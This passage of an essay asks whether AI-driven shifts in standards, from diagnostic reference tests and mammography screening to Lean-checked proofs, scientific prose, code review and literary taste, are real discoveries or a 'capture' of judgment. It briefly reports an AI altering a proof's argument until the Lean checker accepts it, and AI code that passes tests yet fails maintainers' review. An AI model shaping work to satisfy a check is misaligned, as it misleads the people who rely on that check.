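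The FDA's guidance shows the bias with an example of 220 patients. The two tests agree on 211 of them, and researchers check the other nine against a true reference standard, which matches the new test in eight cases and the old test in one. Once they correct the old test's eight errors, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 97.8 percent, but its real sensitivity is 86.3 percent. Both tests missed the disease in six other patients, whom nobody rechecked because the tests agreed.

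A correction of this kind can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would therefore improve the apparent agreement. In its example, settling the nine disagreements by coin flip would add no information about anyone tested, but would raise agreement from 95.9 percent to about 98 percent on average.

The FDA accepts that rechecking disagreements with a true reference standard can show which test is right more often, though not by how much. It is more pessimistic than Glasziou and colleagues about imperfect rechecks, which it thinks provide little or no usable information. Algebraically, Glasziou and colleagues are right if the recheck is equally error-prone for both groups. That condition is doubtful in a laboratory, because the usual recheck is another test of a similar kind and may share the errors of one of the two tests being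 compared. Illness and death are much less likely to share those errors.

Researchers often fail to find an independent recheck. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* examined studies of a new test for gut infections. Only four of the ten studies verified the disagreements between the new test and the standard methods, and the tests they used for this were not independent enough of the tests in dispute. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* assessed an AI program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The researchers accepted every case on which the program and the radiologist's report agreed. Two doctors reviewed the rest, and they could see both the report and the program's output. If that output can sway a doctor who is unsure, some of the program's false alarms will be counted as real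 clots.

As part of the remedy, the doctors who recheck cases should not know what either test showed, and they should recheck some of the agreements too. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops Meier's 1998 suggestion to take a random sample of the agreements. The FDA also wants researchers to use a true reference standard to recheck at least some agreements before they estimate accuracy.

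There is still no official procedure for replacing a standard. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (White, Langendam and colleagues, August 2026) screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that dealt with the question. From these it drew a sequence of steps: decide what the standard is for, show that the current one is imperfect, compare the candidates, and ask whether adopting a new one would improve patient care. It also calls for formal guidance. Five of the six studies that had set up a standard for a particular condition combined several tests into a single standard. That can work well, but the FDA warns against including the new test in the combination, because its results would then be compared partly with themselves.

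### Mammograms, and the cancers that appear later

The best evidence of this kind about AI comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI program determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers.

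With AI, screening detected 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 for those screened without it, a 12 percent reduction.

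Interval cancers, those found between screenings, provide an independent test because neither a radiologist's opinion of a mammogram nor a program's score determines whether a woman later finds a lump. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find. If AI-supported screening catches dangerous cancers that two radiologists would miss, the AI-supported group should have fewer interval cancers.

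The sensitivity figure depends partly on the detection rate, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If AI had found those extra cancers without preventing a single interval cancer, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4 percent. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

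The 12 percent reduction in interval cancers is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by 20 percent or more. They succeeded, but they did not show that it was better. Some commentary went further. *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) introduced the results as "significant decreases", and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the 12 percent reduction a clinically relevant improvement. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of that size.

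AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have surfaced years later, and finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused trouble. An older estimate by a British panel led by Michael Marmot put this second kind at 19 percent of the breast cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening*.

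The European position paper takes the hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for *in-situ* ones, which have not spread into nearby tissue. This is evidence against overdiagnosis, since many in-situ cancers never become dangerous. It isn't conclusive, because an invasive cancer that was never going to cause harm would probably also be small and confined to the breast. The next round of screening should provide more evidence, because if AI found cancers early, there should be fewer left to find among the same women. The radiologists Hall interviewed also pointed out that the trial covered only one round and has no long-term data.

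A comparison of two versions of a mammography program shows why developers should keep checking performance on cancers that screening missed. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent for the older one. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figure was 44.5 percent for the newer version and 45.0 percent for the older one. A developer who looked only at the cancers found by screening would have reported clear progress, even though the newer version was no better at flagging interval cancers.

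Even a perfect reader could not prevent all interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 46 such cancers and judged that 41 percent of the scans had shown no sign of disease. These cancers add noise to the comparison without favouring either side if the groups are alike, but without random assignment the groups may differ. Interval cancers in New South Wales rose by 0.27 per 1,000 screens after clinics replaced film with digital mammography. In *The impact of the Breast Screen NSW transition from film to digital*, Farber, Houssami and Bell (2025) cannot tell whether the new machines missed more cancers or women's risk had increased over the same years.

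### Looking for an umpire elsewhere

The same method can work outside medicine. People collect the cases where the old and new standards disagree and look for an outcome that will differ depending on which standard is right. They make sure that neither standard can influence this outcome, then test it on cases where the standards agree. If it can't separate the obvious successes from the obvious failures, it won't help with the cases where they disagree.

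When judging translated instruction manuals, experienced editors may prefer a terse style, while editors who have worked with AI drafts may prefer a fuller one that explains the reason for each step. A publisher could pick the pages that the two groups rate differently, give them to people who have never seen the machine, and count how many assemble it correctly. The test would take an afternoon, and its result would not depend on anyone's taste in prose.

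In teaching, it takes longer to find out which of two standards is better. Suppose schools start marking science explanations by a scheme that rewards the complete, carefully signposted answers that chatbots write. Some pupils will do well under this scheme and badly under the old one, and others the reverse. A year later, a teacher who has seen neither mark could act as umpire by giving both groups an unfamiliar experiment to plan. But if the school has meanwhile used the new marks to decide who gets the best teachers, the comparison is no longer fair, just as treatment spoils a comparison of medical tests.

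Sometimes there is no umpire. Some medical conditions have no objective test or reference standard, but doctors still need criteria for diagnosing them, as White, Barker and colleagues discuss in *Methods for developing diagnostic criteria for conditions without objective tests*. Poetry is a harder case, because people cannot agree on what a good poem should lead to. Sales, prizes and the admiration of later poets all depend on the taste that may have been captured. An experimenter could count how many lines readers remember after a month, and their opinions of the poem would not change the count. But advertising jingles would score higher than most of Emily Dickinson's poems, so this measure would fail on a case where the old and new judges agree.

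## Where only part of the work can be checked: mathematics, science and software

Mathematicians, scientists and programmers can check part of their work without relying on anyone's taste. Mathematicians now do much of this checking in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, and AI has become good at writing Lean proofs.

### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles that fill roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof that a computer had checked from end to end. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

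The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were typos, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions, but the team also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more serious. The worst problem concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues took an alternative route to the theorem in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

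If mathematicians respond by asking for a computer check before they trust a proof of this length, AI will have changed their standard, and the change will be a discovery. The assumptions were missing regardless of what anyone thinks of AI, and the group theorists who wrote the original articles would also count the omissions as errors. But the episode supports only a modest revision, because the old system of referees and seminars got the theorem right even though it let mistakes through.

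A computer check may also verify a different argument from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the computer accepts it. They found a mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Once people have confirmed that the Lean version states the right theorem, they can rely on it to know that the theorem is true, but it doesn't assure them that the written argument is correct if they want to learn the idea from it.

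### One item on a list of 21

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without an AI's help. She said the citations were often irrelevant and called the central construction "some alien craziness". She still suspected that there was a proof based on a more natural idea.

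Moshkovitz was judging the paper by several standards. It solved a great problem, and she thought people had a lot to learn from it, but she found the exposition terrible. In *What is good mathematics?*, Tao gives an open-ended list of 21 things that mathematicians may mean by "good". They include solving a major problem, inventing a technique, unifying a theory, explaining clearly, choosing worthwhile questions, and being rigorous, beautiful, useful or deep. Tao notes that most of these are somewhat subjective, with the notable exception of rigour.

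Lean therefore checks one item on the list, and a paper that fails on it can still be valuable. When Ben Green and Tao proved that the prime numbers contain arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences, they used a construction from a paper that its authors had retracted because of an unrelated error.

Tao also warns that a field can decline if it pursues one or two of these qualities at the expense of the rest. In one of his imaginary examples, a field consists mainly of ad hoc solutions to unrelated problems, with no common theme or purpose. Mathematics might come to look like this if the general pull toward checkable work took hold there. A department that hired people for solving many crisply stated problems would fill up with such people, and they would train the next generation. Checking proofs in Lean would not reveal the decline, because every theorem could still be correct.

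### Is importance found or chosen?

Some mathematicians think this worry underrates the machines. In the abstract of his 2022 Fields Institute talk, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, Timothy Gowers argued that proving things well and knowing what is worth proving are closely linked. A program that couldn't tell interesting statements from boring ones would waste its effort and prove very little. A similar abstract from the Collège de France adds that a machine's value judgements, like human ones, would reflect objective properties of the whole network of mathematical statements. If so, importance resembles the strength of a Go move, except that mathematics has no final score. People who came to share a strong prover's taste would probably be learning something.

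I doubt Gowers's argument reaches quite that far. To prove theorems, a program has to pick out intermediate statements that are useful to it, and these need not be the ones most useful to people. Venkatesh (2025), in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, gives an example from a competition problem about the common divisors of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a*. He instinctively used arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps only the remainders after division by that prime. Most school algebra still works there. DeepMind's AlphaProof immediately used arithmetic modulo *ab* + 1, which is usually not a prime, so some school algebra fails.

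A number theorist can easily translate between the two solutions. But Venkatesh suggests that arithmetic modulo a prime stands out to mathematicians partly because it suits human minds. If he is right, a strong prover's taste is evidence about what is useful, but that evidence needs to be adjusted for who will use the mathematics.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that importance is not a fact for a machine to discover. Proving a hard theorem used to settle its importance more or less automatically, he says, but it no longer does now that proofs are easy to produce. He thinks mathematicians should now decide openly what they value and shouldn't apologise for "moving the goalposts", just as appraisers could reasonably mark down gold if someone invented alchemy.

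The comparison with gold works well for prestige, which depends on scarcity. It works less well for depth, since a short explanation of a puzzling fact would be worth having even if a machine could produce one every minute. Braverman also says little about how a community could make bad decisions about what to value, though the people deciding may already have spent years reading AI proofs.

Still, the change he describes runs in the opposite direction from capture, because it makes difficulty count for less just as AI gets good at difficult proofs. It is a discovery if mathematicians have realised that difficulty was only ever a sign of something else they cared about, but mere self-protection if they have stopped valuing hard proofs because machines can now write them. One test is whether someone who discounts a hard but unilluminating proof by an AI also discounts one that a famous mathematician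 published in 1975.

So far, AI results do well by standards that people held before AI. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that he feels "in my bones" the importance of a batch of problems that OpenAI's system solved, one of which he had worked on for years as a graduate student. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first such result he found "exciting in itself", rather than as a sign of what AI might do next. Their praise doesn't come from having got used to such work. But people had chosen all these questions beforehand, so we can learn little from these reactions about the questions that mathematicians will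 choose under AI's influence.

Moshkovitz raised the possibility that mathematics could be "heavenly" for people with vision, because AI could help check and carry out their ideas. The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* (2026) reported a rough consensus at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026 that deciding which questions matter was still a job for people. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported that at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, many of those who expected AI to overtake them said mathematics has many goals besides solving open problems. They thought AI could change which goals people should pursue but not why people do mathematics.

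### Concepts that nobody needs to invent

Akshay Venkatesh gives the most detailed version of the worry in his earlier essay, *Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research*. He imagines a program called Alephzero that teaches itself high school and college mathematics and then works through all the exercises in a series of graduate textbooks (quoted in Woit 2022, *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*). The next morning, mathematicians download copies of the program, and Venkatesh asks what happens over the following decade. The Fields Institute's *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics* describes the essay as concerned with how mathematicians negotiate the value of results and come to agree.

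The 2025 essay offers a mechanism in which machines replace concepts as a way to save mental effort. Concepts pack long arguments into ideas that mathematicians can hold in their heads, but people who have machines may stop inventing them. In the appendix to a paper, Venkatesh and his co-author built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says they would not have made the effort if a machine could have found the answer. The theory would then never have existed, though nobody would have judged it worse than the machine's calculation. Mathematicians could lose a good deal in this way even if every judge kept the same taste.

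He thinks mathematical language could change so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would hardly understand each other. A comparison between old and new judges would then fail, because the old ones couldn't read the new work.

But Venkatesh shows that mathematicians have complained of this before. In 1944 André Weil compared the private languages of his contemporaries to Babel. In 1957 a reviewer called a new algebra text "downright unfair" to the young. The abstract style prevailed anyway, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist trained in it, says that nobody should ever again have to read Weil's own book. So when an expert finds new mathematics unreadable, that is only weak evidence that it is worse.

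Fashion can also make experts miss good work. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, solved a problem that Gauss had posed about numbers involving square roots. Mathematicians disregarded his proof, and recognised that it was essentially valid only after he had died and others had proved the same result. Heegner was an outsider, and the book he relied on contained imprecise passages. Venkatesh suspects that its style of explicit calculation had also gone out of fashion. Number theorists now study "Heegner points", which grew out of the same approach.

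### Fruitfulness as a delayed check

*Fruitfulness* is the tendency of good work to lead to more good work, an idea Peli Grietzer takes from Tao in an essay in The Gradient. For example, an elegant proof leads to a useful tool, which leads to a surprising connection. Tao sees this pattern as tentative evidence that the 21 qualities have something in common.

Tao's example is a theorem that Endre Szemerédi proved in the 1970s. If a set contains a positive share of all the whole numbers, it must contain evenly spaced sequences of any length. A community that wanted only correct theorems would have needed no further proofs. But Szemerédi's proof contained a new way to approximate very large networks, and researchers found many unexpected uses for it. Hillel Furstenberg then proved the theorem again by treating it as a question about systems that change over time. Other mathematicians found a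 proof based on generalised networks, and Gowers found one that used Fourier analysis, which breaks patterns into waves. Green and Tao combined ideas from several of these approaches to prove their result about primes.

This check can take decades. Klaus Roth used Fourier analysis in 1953 to prove a special case of Szemerédi's theorem, but the approach led to no further significant progress until Gowers took it up in the 1990s. Someone judging the method's fruitfulness in 1980 might have called it a dead end.

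The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave science a stricter version of the test in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He defined a research programme as a series of theories that share a core of assumptions. Its supporters protect the core by revising other assumptions whenever evidence conflicts with the programme. The programme is *progressive* if the revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the revisions only account for facts that are already known. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after his death. Astronomers had no control over whether the comet returned, although they could choose how often to cite Newton.

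Mathematics has no comets. The nearest equivalent is a method that solves a problem its inventors weren't thinking of.

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so he set no date by which its supporters should give up. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit the standard forbids nothing. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to end a debate, but less of one for someone weighing evidence, who can give a method credit as soon as it solves an unexpected problem and gradually lose confidence in one that keeps producing nothing new.

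### When the AI writes the sequels

Fruitfulness used to be hard to fake because nobody could make hundreds of other mathematicians build on a dull result, but an AI can write the follow-up work itself.

Suppose each paper in a line of work leads, on average, to 0.3 further papers by independent mathematicians. The line soon dies out, and its expected number of follow-up papers is 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + …, or about 0.43. Now suppose the AI that produced the original paper also writes an average of 0.9 follow-ups to every paper in the line. Each paper then leads to 1.2 others on average, and the line keeps growing. After ten rounds it has, on average, about 31 follow-up papers, although the original is no better than before.

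Counting only the papers by independent people doesn't fix the test. After ten rounds they will have written about eight papers instead of 0.43, because the AI has given them many more papers to respond to. The rate of independent follow-ups is still 0.3 per paper, so we should compare that rate instead.

Even independent mathematicians may share a captured taste if they learned from the same AI work. Use in other fields is better evidence that a line of research is worthwhile. In a comment on Woit's post, the mathematician Peter Shor wrote that he could think of almost no other sure sign. An engineer who borrows a theorem needs it to work, whether or not it is fashionable among number theorists. In a 1947 passage that Woit quotes, John von Neumann warned that a subject that has travelled far from its empirical source risks breaking up into "a multitude of insignificant branches", but added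 that neighbouring subjects with closer ties to experience can protect it.

The kind of work that follows a result also matters. If 50 papers each slightly improve the same number, the field may be in another of Tao's declining states, in which people refine results for their own sake. Just three papers, one with a new technique, one with a clearer proof and one with an application, would be better evidence of improvement.

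AI also allows an experiment that Lakatos could not have run. Researchers could save a copy of a proving program from before a new result appeared and list the problems that were open at that date. They would then run the program on the list twice, with and without the result, using the same computing time for each run. If it solved more problems with the result, the result was useful, whoever wrote it. The experiment shows only what is useful to that program, so it would be wise to run a smaller version with graduate students. For scientific predictions, the equivalent precaution is to record the failures, since an AI that makes thousands of predictions will get some right by luck.

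The disproof of Erdős's conjecture looks promising so far by these measures. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the AI's argument drew on a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Their work is independent follow-up, although a famous problem would attract some anyway.

None of these repairs helps with work that finishes a subject. Tao calls the classification of finite simple groups definitive mathematics, and part of its value is that nobody has to look for more such groups. Shor likewise conceded that some worthwhile research never connects with other areas. Fruitfulness is therefore better for confirming a discovery than for exposing capture.

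### Scientific careers, topics and prose

Science offers a large body of follow-up work in which to look for fruitfulness. Papers that build on the same earlier work often cite one another, as they would in a shared discussion. Hao and colleagues' study of AI and the narrowing of scientific topics, published in *Nature* in January 2026, found 22 percent less of this engagement among papers that built on AI papers, even though AI papers attracted more citations.

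In Tao's terms, that looks like a lot of readers and not much of a story. But the same pattern could also arise because researchers use AI as a tool. Biologists in many specialities cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because they use it in their work, and a cancer researcher who does so has no reason to cite a plant scientist who does the same. By Shor's test, such scattered use is a good sign. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to sort the citing papers into those that only use an AI method and those that develop its ideas.

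Hao and colleagues also found that scientists who used AI began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. Leaders choose problems for other people and decide whom to hire, so an early advantage for AI users could turn a narrower choice of topics into a narrower idea of which topics are important. The study shows the advantage and the narrower choice of topics, but not the narrower idea of importance, which would be capture.

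For prose, a standard seems to be moving the other way. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied papers from three large preprint servers, where scientists post work before peer review (*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, *Science*, December 2025). Authors who adopted language models then posted more papers. More complex prose went with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without AI help, but with a worse chance among papers that showed signs of it.

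Polished prose would no longer help editors identify strong science if language models made it equally common in strong and weak manuscripts. Suppose half of all manuscripts are scientifically strong, and that 80 percent of the strong ones and 40 percent of the weak ones have polished prose. A polished manuscript then has a 67 percent chance of being strong. If a language model raises both figures to 95 percent, that chance falls to 50 percent, the same as for any manuscript.

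An editor who stops giving credit for polish is moving away from what AI does well. Her idea of good science is the same, but polished prose no longer helps her identify careful work. This is a discovery about evidence, and it shows that plentiful AI work doesn't always pull a standard towards itself. It might do so less often where the quality is valued for its own sake, as style is in fiction. Editors could also overreact. Kusumegi and colleagues found that language models lower a barrier for scientists who aren't native English speakers, and those scientists would lose out if reviewers treated good prose as a mark against a paper.

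The finding is weaker evidence here because publication depends on referees' opinions and so isn't an outside check on quality. It would help to know whether the polished papers that referees rejected were also harder to replicate.

Institutions have to act before anyone has that evidence. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The cap limits one producer's ability to shape a field through volume, which is how the imaginary magazine editors came to prefer smooth endings. It doesn't measure quality, so an author's two papers can be as thin as before. Times Higher Education reported in November that total submissions had kept rising.

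### Code that passes and code that people keep

Programmers write automated tests that run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. If the tests are good, passing them is strong evidence that the program works today. Maintainers, the people responsible for a shared project, also have to think about the next ten years, so they want code that a stranger can understand and change without breaking something else.

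METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An AI agent attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' tests on 38 percent of them. Human reviewers found none of the code ready to use. Even the code that passed typically needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work because of thin tests, missing documentation or poor style.

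*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a later, larger comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems that scores an AI's solutions by running tests. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI solutions to problems from their own projects, along with 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human solutions, so their decisions are far from consistent. After allowing for this, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer would. They also dated from 2024 and 2025, and today's agents may do better.

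These studies show that test scores overstate how much AI code people would accept, but not that the maintainers are right to reject it. A maintainer may reject code because it will cause trouble later, or because she would have written it differently. If software companies stopped listening to such objections and relied on tests alone, some people would call it capture and others would say the companies had got rid of a prejudice.

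In these fields, unlike in poetry, some standards can be checked against results. If code is hard to maintain, for example, the next person to change it will take longer or make more mistakes. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) used this check in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant, and others without one. New participants then extended the resulting code without AI. Those who were given AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the rest in how long they took or how good their work was.

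That is reassuring about code that developers write with an assistant, but an agent working alone may write messier code. Researchers could use the same design to find out. They could give developers some solutions that maintainers accepted and some that passed the tests but that maintainers rejected, without saying which are which, and time the next change. If the rejected code were just as easy to change, the maintainers would have good reason to relax their standard.

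The answer may depend on who makes the next change. An AI agent might extend tangled code as quickly as tidy code, and a company that used only agents could then decide that readability no longer matters. The experiment should time people as well as agents, because a hospital whose records system fails while its AI service is down will need someone who can read the code.

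## Where there is no outside check: arguing from within the practice

When a poetry jury starts to prefer a new kind of poem, the jurors have no outside check like timing the next programmer or waiting to see which patients fall ill. They can still argue, and some arguments about poetry are better than others. But first they should ask whether a claim that poems have improved can be right or wrong.

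### Can taste improve at all?

Realists about quality say that one poem can be better than another whether or not anyone notices. Their best argument is the way people describe their own changes of mind. A woman who found *Moby-Dick* dull at seventeen and loves it at forty will usually say that she had missed how funny it is, not just that her taste has changed. She treats her old opinion as a mistake, which makes sense only if there was something to miss. But readers' responses are the only way to detect a poem's quality, so a realist who suspects that a whole generation has judged badly has nothing else to check its judgments against.

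Conventionalists think standards of taste resemble table manners. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume sets out the best argument for a view of this kind before rejecting it. The argument is that an opinion about a fact can be wrong because it refers to something beyond itself, but a feeling does not, so "all sentiment is right" and a thousand readers can each feel differently about a poem without any of them being wrong. Conventionalists can add that people in one community tend to agree because they had the same teachers. They can then explain why taste differs between centuries without claiming that people in most centuries failed to see what was good.

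A drawback of their view is that, if it is correct, editors who came to prefer smooth endings could not have discovered anything about endings. They could still have been captured, because capture concerns what caused their preference, and they might resent that. But they could not say that it had made fiction worse.

Hume thought that few people really believe all tastes are equal. Anyone who called John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, the equal of Milton would seem as wrong as someone who said a molehill was as high as Tenerife. People say that tastes are equal when two works are close in merit, but forget it when the works are far apart. Hume therefore proposed a middle position, that the standard of taste is what good judges would agree on.

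### Hume's good judges

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what a good judge is. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one complains of a slight taste of leather and the other of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. For Hume, beauty is a feeling in the reader and not a property of the poem, but some properties of the poem are fitted to produce that feeling in people who can notice them. He adds that the kinsmen would have been the better tasters even if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have been harder to prove.

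Most poems have no outside check to show who judges them well, so we have to recognise good judges in some other way. Hume lists five marks of a good judge. The tests in the last column of the table are modern suggestions.

| Mark | What Hume means | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Noticing small qualities, even when they are mixed together | Alter a few words of a poem and see whether the judge can tell |
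| Practice | Long experience of a kind of work, and more than one reading of the piece | Ask for a second verdict a month later |
| Comparison | Knowing many kinds and degrees of excellence | Find out what the judge has read from before and after the change |
| Freedom from prejudice | Attending only to the work, from the viewpoint of its intended audience | Hide the author's name |
| Good sense | Seeing how the parts serve the purpose of the whole | Ask what a scene is for and check the answer against the text |

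The second reading matters because the first can mislead. Hume says that "a flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies the first reading of anything, and that some florid, superficial beauties please at first but soon lose their appeal. A smooth ending might be a beauty of this kind, and an editor who reads each submission once, quickly, would not discover that.

Hume also relies on the test of time. Readers in Athens and Rome admired Homer two thousand years before Hume wrote, and readers in Paris and London still admired him in Hume's day. These readers had different governments, religions and languages, so no single fashion or authority can explain why they all admired him. Powerful friends may make a bad poet popular for a while, but their influence does not reach foreigners or later generations.

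This is good reasoning, but it depends on the readers having had different influences. If people in Paris, London and Lagos all learn to write with the same few language models, their agreement about a novel will be much weaker evidence than agreement about Homer was. The test is also far too slow for an editor who has to fill next month's issue.

Even good judges will sometimes disagree without anyone being at fault. Hume says that a reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that some people love ornament while others love simplicity. He sees no point in arguing about such preferences, but he thinks a critic is wrong to approve of only one kind of writing and condemn the rest. This suggests asking whether editors whose taste has shifted towards smooth endings can still recognise a superb ragged one. If they can, the change may be blameless, but if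 they no longer see anything in ragged endings, they have lost an ability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that Hume's old-fashioned terms invite conflicting readings. One might take the agreement of good judges to be what makes a poem good, or only the best evidence that it is good. The difference matters little to someone assessing a changed canon, who has to find the good judges first either way.

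### Judges who learned from the new canon

Good judges are hard to find because two of Hume's five marks of a good judge, practice and comparison, come from reading the canon. If AI work has filled the canon, judges will get their practice from AI work and compare new stories with it. Hume also says that the best way to confirm someone's delicacy of taste is to appeal to models that nations and ages have agreed to admire. People would then have to know which works are good before they could identify the judges they need to tell them.

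Hume replies that whether someone has sense, delicacy and an unprejudiced mind is a question of fact, to be argued like any other. This helps with some of the marks of a good judge, since anyone would call a judge inattentive who didn't notice that two stanzas had been swapped. But a captured judge could pass every test in the table except comparison. She might notice everything in a story, read it twice without knowing who wrote it, and still give too much weight to what AI does well.

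She also cannot count on other readers to correct her. Hume trusted that good taste would spread because each person won over to a real poet would win over others, but editors could convert one another to smooth endings in the same way.

Judges trained on the old canon are not neutral either. Someone who has read widely in both canons and prefers the new one is a valuable witness, but her preference alone does not show that the new one is better. John Stuart Mill gave a similar role to people who had experienced both higher and lower pleasures. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), finds Mill's appeal to their bare preferences incoherent. Wanting something does not make it worth wanting, even for someone who cannot stop wanting it, such as an addicted smoker. The witness therefore has to give a reason for her preference that matters to people who prefer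 the old canon.

### How one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre has an account of how such a reason is possible without a neutral judge. He opens his 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* with ordinary people whose understanding of their lives has collapsed. In one example, a man who believed his employers valued him highly is suddenly fired. Besides learning what they really thought, he needs to know how he misread them, or he will have no reason to trust his reading of the next employer.

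MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. According to *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019), he holds that people resolve such a crisis by constructing a new story that explains both how they could intelligibly have held their old beliefs and how those beliefs could have misled them so badly. MacIntyre applies the idea to whole traditions in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). His argument can be set out in four steps.

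1. A tradition runs into problems that its own members recognise and cannot solve.
2. Someone inside it, or in a rival tradition, finds a solution.
3. The people who accept the solution can also explain why the old approach was bound to fail at that point.
4. They can fit the solution and the explanation into the longer history of the tradition, so that its members can see what they are keeping.

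The standard example is Galileo. Physicists in the tradition of Aristotle held that nothing moves unless something is moving it. They were therefore puzzled that a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon, and philosophers at Padua looked in vain for whatever was still pushing it. Later physicists, with the idea of inertia, held that a moving body needs no push to keep going. They could explain both the cannonball's flight and why the Paduans had searched so long without success, since there was nothing to find. The Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of their rivals.

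MacIntyre thinks that even the winners can never claim that "now we possess the truth", because people in a crisis learn that they may turn out to be wrong again. He complains that philosophers usually behave like Jane Austen's Emma, who goes straight from admitting an error to a new certainty. He would prefer them to be like Hamlet, who also learns to doubt his grounds for certainty.

Fiction has no physical test, but critics can still find evidence against a rule for good writing without using anyone else's standard. If the people who defend the rule love books that break it, or are bored by books that follow it perfectly, they have reason to doubt it.

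### Why the move back matters

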